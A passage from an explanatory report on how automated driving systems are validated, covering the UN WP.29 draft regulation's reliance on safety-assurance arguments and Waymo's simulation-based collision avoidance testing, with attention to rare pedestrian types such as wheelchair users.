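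WP.29 developed a parallel Global Technical Regulation with the same three kinds of testing. The law firm Sidley describes the draft as relying on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics. Under such an approach, a manufacturer has to argue that its own tests are sufficient, and an assessor has to judge that argument, because there is no required detection rate for groups such as wheelchair users. This lets assessors ask about unusual pedestrians, but two assessors could ask for very different things.

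Guidance may reduce those differences. WP.29's working party on automated vehicles was still revising a draft interpretation document in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs records indicate that a vote was expected in March 2027. The international motoring federation FIA's statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

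### Simulation in Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published more about its safety case than most developers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the overall approach. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022) explains one part of the evidence, which relies entirely on simulation. Both describe the company's methods at the time.

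Collision avoidance testing covers situations where another road user creates a sudden danger, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of the vehicle. Waymo collected these situations from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge. It built the simulations from sensor data that was either simulated or recorded on a test track or public roads, and calibrated the simulator with data from years of testing. It then compared the software's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger.

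Comparing the software with a human model in the same scenes partly avoids the problem of exposure. If the software did better with every type of pedestrian, it would do better overall however the types were weighted. But if it did better with walkers and worse with wheelchair users, Waymo would need the weights to calculate the overall result, and wheelchair users would have good reason to object to a favourable total.

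The source of the scenarios also matters. Waymo can record real sensor data of a person in a wheelchair by staging the scene on a track, which avoids many of the rendering errors described earlier. Crash data shows which situations are dangerous for human drivers, but a person in a T-rex costume may rarely appear in it because human drivers notice the costume easily, even if a detector has trouble with it.

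Kusano and colleagues argue that repeated searches for new scenarios, together with more than ten years of road testing, produce a set of scenarios that converges on a representative one for a given area. This is Waymo's answer to the objection about unlisted types. Outsiders could check it fairly easily if Waymo published the number of encounters in each city and the number of pedestrian types that occurred only once. They could then calculate the Good-Turing estimate and see whether it is still falling.
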